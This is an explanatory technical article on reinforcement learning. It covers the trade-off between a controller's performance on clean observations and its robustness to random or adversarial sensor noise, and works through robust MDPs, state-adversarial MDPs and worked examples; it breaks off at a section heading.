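# The trade-off between nominal performance and robustness to noisy observations in reinforcement learning

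## What does it mean for a controller to be robust to noisy observations?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a controller by trial and error. The controller, called the agent, acts on its surroundings, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that collects more reward. Much of this training takes place in simulators, where the agent can read the exact state of the simulated world. A real machine has to rely on noisy sensors. Engineers therefore want controllers that still perform well when the readings are inaccurate, and several training methods produce them. These controllers often do worse than ordinary ones when the readings are accurate, and researchers disagree about how much of that loss is unavoidable.

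A vehicle that has to stay in the middle of its lane, steering by a position sensor, is enough to introduce the concepts involved.

### The task and the policy

The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For the vehicle, the state is its position and heading, the actions are steering angles, and the transition probabilities come from the physics of tyres and road. The reward might be one point for every moment near the centre line. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

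A policy π is the rule for choosing actions: π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. Its expected return is the sum of the rewards it collects, with later rewards counting for less:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

The expectation averages over starting states and any randomness in the environment or the policy. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is weighted by about 0.37. Experimental papers often report the undiscounted total reward over an episode, so their figures are on a different scale from the formula.

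Two functions break the return down by situation. The value function V^π(s) is the expected return from state s onwards. The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and follows π from then on. Two equations link them:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a),\qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

The Q-function measures how much a single mistake reduces the expected return. If a bad reading makes the vehicle steer left where π would have steered right, the loss is Q^π(s, right) − Q^π(s, left), assuming good readings afterwards. When there are finitely many states and actions, at least one deterministic policy achieves the highest possible value in every state, and its return is J*.

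All of this assumes that the agent knows the state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) treats that assumption as a simplification of a more general model, the partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives only observations derived from a hidden state. Sensor noise makes the vehicle's state partially observable. If the vehicle is 30 centimetres left of centre and the sensor reports 10 centimetres right, the policy picks a steering angle that suits the reported position, but the vehicle moves from its true position.

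### Where the disturbance enters

"Robust" reinforcement learning covers several largely unrelated problems. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi et al., 2025), a benchmark of more than sixty simulated tasks, sorts them by where the disturbance enters the loop between agent and environment. The disturbance can alter the agent's observations, its actions on their way to the motors (as when a vehicle's steering column has some play in it), or the environment itself (as when the real road is more slippery than the simulated one).

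The classical case of robustness in reinforcement learning is robustness to changed dynamics. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) shows the usual set-up, which has a nominal model of the environment and separate limits on how far the true transition probabilities and rewards may differ from it. This is called a robust Markov decision process (MDP), and the agent must solve it for the worst case within those limits. For example, on an unexpectedly wet road, a vehicle's controller has the correct current position but mispredicts the next one, whereas a noisy sensor on a familiar road makes its estimate of the current position wrong.

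Gu and colleagues count a corrupted reward signal among the disturbances of observation, but this corruption does its damage during training. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) points out that the reward function has no direct effect on a policy's performance once training is over. A trained policy takes only the state as input, and observation noise in the narrow sense disturbs that input without changing the motors, the road or the true rewards.

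### Random noise and the worst case

A sensor can be wrong by accident, or it can be wrong in whatever way hurts most. For accidental error, Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, use a noise kernel T(y | s), the probability of reading y when the true state is s. Noise of this kind has the same effect as swapping the policy for a blurred copy of itself, which averages the policy's actions over all the readings that state s might produce:

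$$\pi_T(a\mid s)=\sum_y T(y\mid s)\,\pi(a\mid y)$$

The worst-case definition of robustness needs no probabilities, only a perturbation set B(s), for instance every position within 10 centimetres of the true one, and an adversary ν that picks the reading ν(s) from that set to make the return as low as possible. The idea came from image classification. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts how early work adapted adversarial examples, small input changes that mislead a classifier, and found that policies can be just as sensitive.

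A controller that appears robust when tested with random noise can still fail when the noise is chosen to harm it. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, trained an ordinary policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and then disturbed its observations within a small fixed bound. The policy scored 3,081 on clean observations and 2,923 under random noise, a drop of about 5%. Under the most damaging of the attacks they tried, it scored 79.

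Random noise can also do a lot of harm. Jarne Ornia and colleagues used small grid worlds in which the agent observes each cell's content as an integer code (empty, obstacle, lava, goal), so noise can make one kind of object look like another. In a task with moving obstacles, an ordinary policy's score fell from 0.91 on clean observations to 0.23 under uniform random noise. The harm from random noise depends on its size and on what the observation encodes.

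If the noise never leaves B(s), the noisy return cannot fall below the worst-case return, because an adversary can always choose perturbations at least as damaging as the random ones. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so this guarantee does not cover it when B(s) is bounded. Worst-case returns measured in experiments come from the strongest attack tried, so the true worst-case return can be lower than the published figure if a stronger attack exists.

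### Three returns, a gap and a loss

Five quantities follow from these definitions:

- Nominal return, on exact observations: J(π).
- Noisy return, under a stated noise kernel T: J_T(π) = J(π_T).
- Worst-case return, over a stated perturbation set B: J_B(π) = min over ν of J(π∘ν), where π∘ν is the policy acting on the adversary's readings.
- Robustness gap: G(π) = J(π) − J_T(π), or J(π) − J_B(π) for the worst case.
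- Nominal loss: L(π) = J* − J(π), the return that the policy gives up on clean readings.

Substituting the last two into the second gives

$$J_T(\pi)=J^{*}-L(\pi)-G(\pi)$$

The noisy return falls short of the ideal by the sum of the nominal loss and the gap. A method that shrinks the gap therefore improves the noisy return only if it increases the nominal loss by less than it reduces the gap.

For example, suppose gusts push the vehicle to the left or right of the centre line with equal probability, independently at each step. Steering back towards the centre earns a reward of 1, steering the other way earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so a policy that is always right has a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The sensor reports the wrong side 20% of the time. An adversary, if present, can choose which side is reported. We can compare three policies: one that follows the sensor, one that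 always steers left, and one that tosses a fair coin at each step to choose between those two rules.

| Policy | Nominal return | Noisy return | Worst-case return | Gap under noise | Nominal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the sensor | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Coin toss between the two | 7.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Always steers left | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Going down the table, the gap under noise shrinks to zero, but the noisy return gets steadily worse. The worst-case return improves, though no policy can guarantee more than 5, because an adversary could make the sensor worthless by reporting "left" at every step. Always steering left is the best policy for that worst case, but it is a poor choice when the sensor errs one time in five.

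### What papers call robustness

Published work uses the word for at least three different measurements, and on the little table above they disagree about which policy is best.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues measure the absolute gap, J(π) − J(π_T), which they call the robustness regret. A policy with zero regret counts as maximally robust. A policy that always steers a vehicle left meets this standard because noisy observations never change its actions.

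*Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin, 2025) measures robustness with a relative gap called the rate of excess risk, which is the increase in cost under noise divided by the cost without noise. Li and colleagues similarly define robustness using rewards, as the fractional change in return under attack.

Ratios have problems of their own. Adding one point to every reward in the lane example doesn't change the best way to steer, but the sensor-following policy now goes from 20 to 18 instead of from 10 to 8, so its relative gap halves from 20% to 10%. Negative returns can also produce losses above 100%. In Li and colleagues' tests, an ordinary policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, fell from 5,048 to −213, a loss of 104%. The problem is worse with costs, because a bad policy starts with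 a high cost and therefore has a large denominator. If each wrong turn costs the vehicle one unit, the coin-tossing policy's cost rises from 2.5 to 3.5, a rate of 40%, while the sensor-following policy's cost rises from 0 to 2, an infinite rate. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues use this rate to compare training settings, but it measures only how far each policy degrades, not how good it was to begin with.

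Other authors measure the return under disturbance itself. Gu and colleagues mostly use performance in the environment where the policy will be deployed. *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* (2024) uses a similar measure for changed dynamics. It varies two physical parameters, such as body mass and friction, over a grid and records the lowest average reward at a given distance from the nominal setting. A policy cannot score well on such measures merely by being insensitive, but they don't show how it performs with clean readings. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) ranks methods on Atari video games by the clean reward plus a third of the summed rewards at several perturbation strengths. This score counts both clean and perturbed performance, but two methods can reach the same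 score with very different nominal returns.

### Policies that ignore their observations

The zero in the bottom row of the table follows from a general result. If a policy takes the same action, or draws from the same distribution of actions, whatever it observes, then averaging over possible readings gives back the same policy. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that every such constant policy has zero regret under every noise kernel, however badly the policy performs.

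Training can converge to a constant policy that is maximally robust but never solves the task. This often happened in the same grid worlds when Jarne Ornia and colleagues applied their robustness objective from the first step. The agent earns almost nothing in these worlds until it first solves the task, so the ordinary objective barely guides learning early on, and the robustness objective dominated. They avoided this by training the agent on the task alone for the first third of training.

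A controller can also be useful without using any sensor readings. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues, 2023) tests simple oscillators on simulated legged robots. Each joint follows a preset wave regardless of sensor readings, so sensor noise or failure had no effect on these controllers. Policies from soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used learning algorithm, beat the oscillators on most tasks with clean readings but deteriorated quickly under noise. On a simulated four-legged robot with elastic joints, SAC reached 0.81 metres per second without noise and the oscillators reached 0.55. The oscillators' gap under sensor noise is therefore zero, but their nominal loss on that robot is at least 0.26 metres per second. Random pushes to the body did reduce the oscillators' performance.

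However, a policy may be able to ignore a particular sensor without losing nominal performance. Raffin and colleagues retrained SAC with noise on the one sensor they had been disturbing, and the new policy learned to disregard it. They took this, together with the oscillators' success, to suggest that the sensor was not essential for good performance in those tasks and that the original policy had been needlessly sensitive to it. A small gap can therefore accompany a serious loss of nominal performance or no loss at all.

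### What a claim of "no trade-off" has to show

Testing such a claim requires the nominal return and the noisy (or worst-case) return of both the new policy and a well-trained standard policy. Li and colleagues report all four returns for Ant, another simulated four-legged robot. Under the strongest attack, their adversarially trained policy lost less than 4% of its return, while the standard policy's return fell from 5,381 to −3,107. On clean readings, however, the robust policy's return was only 1,709, about a third of the standard policy's. Under random noise, the standard policy's return was still 5,329, compared with 2,026 for the robust one. The robust policy is therefore the better choice against attacks but not for ordinary sensor noise.

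The robust policy scores 317 points higher with random noise than without it. This difference is well within the spread between runs (±564 on the clean score) and may be due to chance. The blurred policy π_T is itself a possible policy for the noiseless task, so its return cannot exceed J*. Any policy that truly gains from noise must therefore have a nominal loss at least as large as the gain.

The choice of standard policy matters because nobody knows the optimal return J* for tasks of this size, so researchers have to use the best ordinary policy available instead. If that policy is weak, the nominal loss looks smaller than it is. The comparison also depends on whether each policy was trained with noise. Gu and colleagues find that standard algorithms degrade faster when noise is present only in evaluation than when it is present in both training and evaluation. If a method trained with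 noise beats a baseline trained without it, the advantage may therefore come from the exposure to noise and not from the method's particular technique.

Some papers report that robust training raises the nominal return. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* finds this in some tasks and suggests that standard training had produced policies that were not smooth enough. The nominal loss cannot be negative by definition, so if the gain is real, the standard policy was not optimal. Longer or better standard training might have achieved the same improvement.

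## How is observation noise written as a robust Markov decision process?

Most work on worst-case observations borrows from the theory of robust MDPs, which deals with uncertain transition probabilities and assumes that the agent sees the true state. The theory dates back to the 1970s, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a current account of it. With noisy observations, finding the worst-case return of a given policy is a robust MDP calculation, but finding the policy with the best worst-case return is a different and harder kind of problem.

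### Uncertain transition probabilities

Suppose engineers estimate how a vehicle moves from a limited log of test drives. Their estimate of P(s′ | s, a) has error bars, and many transition kernels (complete tables of transition probabilities) fit the log about equally well. A robust MDP collects these kernels in an uncertainty set 𝒫. The task is to find the policy with the highest return when an imaginary opponent, whom researchers call nature, picks the kernel that suits the policy worst:

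$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;J(\pi,P)$$

Here J(π, P) is the expected return of π when the environment follows P.

The difficulty depends on the shape of 𝒫. If a single unknown number, such as the friction of the road, determines the transition probabilities everywhere, the worst case has to use the same friction in every bend. A value that lowers the policy's return in one bend may raise it in the next, so an algorithm can't search for the worst case one state at a time. Grand-Clément shows that for general convex sets it is NP-hard even to decide whether the worst-case return of one fixed policy falls below a threshold. No known algorithm solves all such problems in reasonable time.

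Rectangularity is an assumption that removes this difficulty. A set is s-rectangular if nature can pick the transition probabilities out of each state independently of its picks in other states. It is (s, a)-rectangular if nature can also pick separately for each action:

$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s}\mathcal{P}_{s}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathcal{P}=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$$

For the vehicle, this means nature can put ice in one bend and dry asphalt in the next. In *Robust Markov Decision Process*, Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018) consider that such sets can be very conservative, because real transition probabilities often depend on a few common factors. A policy may then give up nominal return to guard against combinations that cannot occur. In their two numerical examples, a robust policy computed for a set with common factors had a better nominal return than one computed for an s-rectangular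 set.

### The robust Bellman operator

With a rectangular set, an algorithm can work state by state. It starts from any guess v at the values of the states and replaces it with a better one:

$$(\mathcal{L}v)(s)=\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big]$$

In the robust Bellman operator, the agent chooses a distribution over actions in state s, nature responds with the worst transition probabilities out of s, and v gives the value of the next state.

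Repeating the step converges because the operator is a contraction. Take two guesses v and w that differ by at most δ in any state. For any one choice of actions and kernel, v and w enter the right-hand side only as an average multiplied by γ, so the two results differ by at most γδ. Taking the minimum over kernels and then the maximum over actions cannot widen that difference. Hence

$$\max_s\big|(\mathcal{L}v)(s)-(\mathcal{L}w)(s)\big|\le\gamma\,\max_s\big|v(s)-w(s)\big|$$

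With γ = 0.99, every round removes at least 1% of the remaining error, and all starting guesses lead to the same fixed point v*.

A fixed point is only useful if some policy achieves it. Grand-Clément's proof of the contraction doesn't use rectangularity, but the next step uses it to guarantee that nature's worst choices in the separate states combine into one kernel in 𝒫. The agent's best choices must likewise combine into one policy. They do when the agent sees the state, because it can choose π(· | s) separately for each s, but this no longer holds with noisy observations.

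For a compact, convex, s-rectangular set, Grand-Clément proves that some stationary policy (one that uses only the current state and never changes over time) is optimal from every starting state, and that no policy with memory does better. This policy may have to randomise. In one of his examples, with two states, two actions and γ = 0.5, always choosing the same action in the uncertain state guarantees a return of 0, whichever action it is, while choosing the first action with probability √3 − 1, about 0.73, guarantees about 0.85. For (s, a)-rectangular sets, some deterministic policy is optimal.

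Whether the set of possible kernels is convex also matters, as another of his examples shows. In one state, one action leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, and the agent then returns to the same choice. The set is not convex because it contains only two kernels, which differ in which action is rewarded, and nature picks one of them for the whole run. The best stationary policy chooses between the actions with equal probability every time. A policy with memory can choose at random once, observe the result and take the right action from then on. For γ = 0.9, memory raises the guaranteed return from about 2.4 to about 4.3.

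### The state-adversarial MDP

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP), in which an adversary perturbs the agent's observations rather than the environment's dynamics. The SA-MDP adds to an ordinary MDP an adversary ν, which replaces the true state s with an observation ν(s) chosen from a perturbation set B(s). The agent draws its action from π(a | ν(s)), but the reward and the next state still depend on s.

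Zhang and colleagues assume that ν is deterministic, depends only on the current state and doesn't change over time. Many attacks on trained neural networks fit this description, because the network's weights are fixed and the same input leads to the same perturbation.

For a fixed policy and a fixed adversary, the two merge into a single policy π∘ν, and the ordinary Bellman equations apply. This is their Theorem 1. Theorem 2 covers a fixed policy facing its worst adversary. The policy's worst-case values are the fixed point of

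$$(\mathcal{L}^{\pi}v)(s)=\min_{y\in B(s)}\;\sum_a\pi(a\mid y)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big]$$

and this operator is also a contraction with factor γ.

The proof treats the adversary's problem as an ordinary MDP. The adversary sees the true state, its action is the observation y that it shows the agent, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. An ordinary MDP has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every state, so one deterministic adversary is at least as bad for π as any other, randomised or not, from every starting state. In a small environment, a program can compute the worst-case values by repeatedly setting the value of each state s to the lowest result over all y in B(s) until the values converge.

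### Why the SA-MDP is not an ordinary robust MDP

For a fixed policy, Theorem 2 is the same kind of calculation as in a robust MDP. If the true state is s and the adversary displays y, the next state has the distribution

$$P^{\pi}_{y}(s'\mid s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid y)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

Letting y range over B(s) gives every distribution that the adversary can bring about in s. Its choice in one state doesn't restrict its choice in another, so these distributions form an s-rectangular uncertainty set:

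$$\mathcal{P}^{\pi}=\prod_{s}\big\{P^{\pi}_{y}(\cdot\mid s)\,:\,y\in B(s)\big\}$$

The set in an SA-MDP depends on the policy, as the superscript π indicates, whereas a robust MDP fixes 𝒫 before the policy is chosen. If π has the same action distribution for every observation, all values of y have the same effect and the set contains a single kernel. If π reacts sharply to small changes in its input, the set can be large. Merging the sets of all possible policies into one would not solve this problem, because nature could then choose the actions itself and every policy would have the same guarantee.

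A similar problem arises for the agent, because π(· | y) determines its actions in every state that the adversary can disguise as y. The robust Bellman operator relies on choosing the best actions for each state separately and combining them into a policy. In an SA-MDP, however, two states that look alike may need different actions, and the policy has only one action distribution for both. A variant called the intrinsic state-adversarial MDP (ISA-MDP) rules out this conflict by letting the adversary show only observations that have the same optimal action as the true state.

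### A three-state example

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict with an example that has three states and two actions, stay and move. Moving takes the agent from S1 to S2, from S2 to S3, and from S3 back to S1. The agent earns a reward of 1 for moving out of S1 or staying in S2 or S3, and nothing otherwise. With γ = 0.99, a policy that earns 1 at every step has a value of 100. The adversary can make any state look like any other.

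| Policy | Nominal value from S1, S2, S3 | Worst-case value from S1, S2, S3 |
|---|---|---|
| Move on reading S1, stay on reading S2 or S3 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 |
| Stay with probability 0.5 | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7, 65.9, 63.4 | 60.7, 65.9, 63.4 |

The first four rows are cases from Zhang and colleagues, and the fifth follows from the same Bellman equations. The policy in the first row is optimal on clean observations. The adversary defeats it by showing the agent S2 when the true state is S1, and S1 when the true state is S2 or S3. The agent then takes the wrong action in every state and never earns any reward.

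Of the eight deterministic policies, six stay on some readings and move on others, and the adversary can reduce all six to zero in the same way. The other two ignore the reading. "Always stay" does worse than the coin toss from S1, and "always move" does worse from every state. This proves Theorem 3, that an SA-MDP can have a randomised policy that no deterministic policy matches in all states. In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as the randomised one.

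By Theorem 4, an SA-MDP need not have a memoryless policy that is best in every state, even if randomised policies are allowed. "Always stay" earns 100 from S2 and from S3, the highest possible value, so a policy that is best in every state must also earn 100 from both. Because the adversary can display any reading in those two states, such a policy would have to stay on every reading. But then it would earn 0 from S1, where the coin toss earns 50.

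The example also shows what goes wrong if we treat the SA-MDP as a robust MDP and maximize Zhang and colleagues' operator over policies separately in each state. The new operator is still a contraction, but its fixed point, 100 in all three states, is only an upper bound on what a memoryless policy can achieve. The maximum selects "always move" in S1 and "always stay" in the other two states, and the adversary can't affect either policy, but no single memoryless policy can do both.

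Theorem 4 rules out a policy that is best from all starting states at once. But for a given starting distribution and finitely many states and actions, a best memoryless policy exists, because the worst-case return varies continuously with the policy's probabilities. In this example, the adversary can always display the same state, so the observations carry no information and the best memoryless policy stays with the same probability whatever it observes. That probability is 1 when starting from S2 or S3 and about 0.9 when starting from S1. The policy that stays with probability 0.9 does better than the coin toss in all three states.

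If the agent starts in each state equally often, "always stay" has a worst-case return of 66.7, the best of any memoryless policy. Its nominal loss is 33.3 and its robustness gap is zero, while the nominally optimal policy has no nominal loss but a gap of 100. Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 5 bounds the gap by how much the policy's action distribution can change within B(s). If a policy ignores its readings, that distribution cannot change, so the gap is zero.

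### Random noise

Jarne Ornia and colleagues call an MDP with a noise kernel T(y | s) an observationally disturbed MDP. The blurred policy π_T, which they write as ⟨π, T⟩, takes the place of π∘ν, and its values satisfy

$$V(s)=\sum_y T(y\mid s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid y)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

Compared with Theorem 2, an average over the possible readings replaces the minimum over B(s).

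That change can make a large difference. Suppose the sensor in the three-state example reports S1, S2 or S3 with equal probability, whatever the true state. The nominally optimal policy then stays with probability 2/3 in every state. Its value is between 55 and 56 from each starting state, compared with 100 on clean observations and 0 against the adversary. A policy that stays with probability 0.9 does better, with a value of at least 60.7.

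Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe the SA-MDP as the special case in which T puts all its probability on a single observation. This is accurate once the adversary is fixed. Before that, the most damaging T depends on the policy, whereas installing a different controller does not change a real sensor's errors.

Random noise creates the same conflict between states as an adversary does. If two states can both produce the reading y, changing π(· | y) alters the agent's behaviour in both. The blurred policies are therefore only a subset of all policies, and an algorithm can't find the best one by choosing actions for each true state separately. The problem is harder in the setting of Jarne Ornia and colleagues, where the agent can see the true state during training but has no information about the noise T, so it can't directly maximise the noisy return.

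### The partially observable MDP

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives observation o in state s with a fixed probability p(o | s). An observationally disturbed MDP is a POMDP whose observations have the same form as states. POMDP methods usually take the observation probabilities as known and let the policy use its whole history, whereas Jarne Ornia and colleagues' policies use only the current observation. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) notes that optimal policies for POMDPs typically need the history. Even the best policy that uses only the current observation can therefore fall short of the best possible return under noise.

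Unlike a POMDP, which has fixed observation probabilities, an SA-MDP lets the adversary choose them in response to the policy. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) explains that the agent's problem becomes a POMDP once the adversary commits to a rule, even a randomised one. Without such a commitment, the two sides play a one-sided partially observable stochastic game, in which the adversary sees the true state and the agent sees only what the adversary displays.

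The SA-MDP can also be written with an uncertainty set that doesn't depend on the policy. Let the state be the pair (s, y) of the true state and the displayed observation, and let the agent see only y. After an action a, the new true state s′ follows P(s′ | s, a) as before, and nature picks the new observation y′ from B(s′). Because the observation is now part of the transition, nature has the same options for every policy. The uncertainty set is also (s, a)-rectangular. However, the agent no longer sees the full state, so the theorems about optimal stationary policies no longer apply.

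This construction is a robust POMDP, a model with both hidden states and uncertain transition probabilities. Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, prove that robust POMDPs with (s, a)-rectangular uncertainty sets, each the convex hull of finitely many distributions, are equivalent to partially observable stochastic games. For discounted rewards, an algorithm can approximate the optimal expected value of such a model to any precision, but no algorithm can decide in every case whether that value exceeds a given threshold. If the agent sees the state, this question is decidable and belongs to a much easier complexity class. These results concern robust POMDPs in general, so a particular SA-MDP may still be easy to solve.

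### Policies with memory

Zhang and colleagues left open whether memory would restore a policy that is best in every state. In their three-state example, an agent with memory that knows it starts in S1 can move once and then stay for ever, earning the full 100 against any adversary. The best memoryless policy from S1 earned 60.7. The agent with memory needs no sensor because movement is deterministic, so it can work out its position from its own actions.

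But the same plan earns 99 from S2 and nothing from S3. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to prove that even when policies can use memory, there may be no single policy that is best from every starting state. An agent that starts in S1 must move at once to earn 100, an agent that starts in S2 must stay, and the adversary can show both the same first reading.

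Grand-Clément shows that in a robust MDP with any uncertainty set, a single policy with memory can be optimal from every starting state, because the agent sees where it starts and follows the plan for that state. In an SA-MDP, the adversary can hide the starting state, so the agent may not know which plan to follow.

Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that finite SA-MDPs with a fixed starting distribution always have a solution if the agent and the adversary may both use their full history. The policies with the best worst-case return are exactly those that belong to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

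To compute such a pair approximately, they divide each time step into two halves. The adversary picks the observation in the first half and the agent acts in the second, each waiting while the other moves. They discount by √γ per half-step and scale the rewards to match, so the total return is unchanged. An existing game-solving algorithm, adapted to these restricted moves, then tightens upper and lower bounds on the value until the bounds nearly meet.

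The running time grows quickly with the horizon. On randomly generated games, every two additional time steps multiplied it by 20 to 30, and a game with ten steps and four actions took about 37 minutes on one processor core.

Kaplowitz and colleagues also solved a twelve-step version of Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road. With the default settings, the agent could play optimally without looking at the screen, so the adversary had no effect. They therefore chose the start at random from two situations with similar screens. The value of the game was 0.857 without an adversary. With an adversary, it was about 0.759 when neither side had memory and 0.817 when both did, so memory recovered about 59% of the loss. This result comes from one short game with two possible starts, and they point out that giving both sides memory could in theory also leave the agent worse off.

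The table sets out the models for finitely many states and actions. "Every start" means that one policy is optimal whatever the starting state.

| Model | Who chooses the disturbance | What the policy can use | What solution exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP | Nobody | The true state | A deterministic stationary policy, optimal from every start |
| Robust MDP, (s, a)-rectangular | Nature, separately for each state and action | The true state | A deterministic stationary policy, optimal from every start |
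| Robust MDP, s-rectangular and convex | Nature, separately for each state | The true state | A stationary policy, possibly randomised, optimal from every start |
| SA-MDP, memoryless policy | An adversary that responds to the policy | The displayed observation | An optimal policy for a given starting distribution, possibly randomised; there may be none for every start |
| SA-MDP, policy with memory | An adversary that responds to the policy | All displayed observations and its own past actions | An equilibrium for a given starting distribution; there may be no policy that is optimal from every start |
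| Observationally disturbed MDP, memoryless policy | Chance, with a fixed kernel T that is unknown in training | The current noisy reading | An optimal policy for a given T and starting distribution, possibly randomised |
| POMDP | Chance, with known observation probabilities | All observations and its own past actions | An optimal policy that generally depends on the history |

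## Must a controller give up nominal return to become robust?

A policy that is optimal under disturbance has zero nominal loss only if it is also optimal on clean observations. At least one policy therefore has to belong to both sets of optimal policies:

$$\arg\max_{\pi}J(\pi)\;\cap\;\arg\max_{\pi}J_B(\pi)\neq\varnothing$$

For random noise, J_T replaces J_B. If the two sets overlap, a controller can be robust without losing nominal return, so a loss in experiments points to the training method. If they don't overlap, even perfect training must sacrifice some nominal return or some robustness.

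For worst-case disturbance, a simple argument limits how much. Let π* be optimal on clean observations and π_B optimal in the worst case, and suppose the adversary may also leave the observation alone. Then

$$J(\pi_B)\;\ge\;J_B(\pi_B)\;\ge\;J_B(\pi^{*})=J^{*}-G(\pi^{*})$$

so the nominal loss of π_B is at most G(π*), the robustness gap of the ordinary optimal policy. If that policy is already hard to attack, making it fully robust cannot cost much.

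### A choice between two states

Suppose a task lasts one step, and the true state is A or B with equal probability. Each state has a matching action that gives a reward of 10. The action that matches the other state gives −10, and a safe action gives 4 in both states. A policy that chooses the action matching its observation with probability q, and the safe action otherwise, has a nominal return of 10q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 6q. If an adversary swaps the observations, the return is −10q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 14q.

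The nominal return is highest at q = 1 and the worst-case return is highest at q = 0, so no policy maximizes both. Acting against the reading doesn't help, because the adversary can then show the true state. The safe action maximizes the worst-case return but lowers the nominal return by 6.

Now suppose the sensor swaps the readings at random with probability p. The noisy return is

$$(1-p)(4+6q)+p(4-14q)=4+(6-20p)\,q$$

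This increases with q as long as p is below 0.3.

| Policy | Nominal return | Noisy return, p = 0.1 | Noisy return, p = 0.2 | Noisy return, p = 0.4 | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching action (q = 1) | 10 | 8 | 6 | 2 | −10 |
| Matching action half the time (q = 0.5) | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | −3 |
| Safe action (q = 0) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

At p = 0.2, the matching action is optimal with and without noise, though noise reduces its return from 10 to 6. The same policy can therefore be optimal in both settings and still have a large robustness gap. Designing this controller for an adversary would lower its return by 6 points on clean readings and by 2 points under the sensor's actual noise. Between p = 0.3 and p = 0.7, the safe action is best. Above 0.7, the readings are wrong so often that the controller does best by doing the opposite of what they suggest, which would earn −10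 on clean readings.

The size of the loss depends on the rewards. If the safe action gives a reward of 9.9 instead of 4, the policy with the best worst-case return gives up only 0.1 of nominal return and raises the worst-case return from −10 to 9.9. *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (Li, Lan and Zhao, 2022) gives a similar example for uncertain transitions. The agent can go right for an immediate reward of 1, or go left along a chain of states to a final reward worth 1.01 after discounting. Left is optimal in the nominal model. If the chain has 100 links and each fails 1% of the time, going left is worth only about 0.37, while going right is still worth 1. Going right is therefore the robust choice, and it gives up only 0.01 of nominal return.

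Jarne Ornia and colleagues expect that guaranteeing robustness will, in general, move a policy away from the nominal optimum. Their analysis also identifies when it need not. They define the noise disadvantage of a policy in state s as

$$D^{\pi}(s,T)=V^{\pi}(s)-\sum_a\pi_T(a\mid s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

If acting once on a noisy reading, and on clean readings afterwards, loses no return in any state, then the policy's robustness gap is provably zero. For a nominally optimal policy, this happens when noise only replaces one optimal action with another. The policy then earns the optimal nominal return J* under noise too, so it is optimal both with and without noise.

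They also show that the trade-off depends heavily on the reward function. For any noise kernel and any ergodic MDP (roughly, one where every policy keeps returning to every state), some reward function, such as a constant one, makes every policy maximally robust, while another makes only the policies that the noise does not alter maximally robust. The sensor and the dynamics alone therefore don't determine whether robustness will reduce nominal return.

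### Adversaries that cannot change the best action

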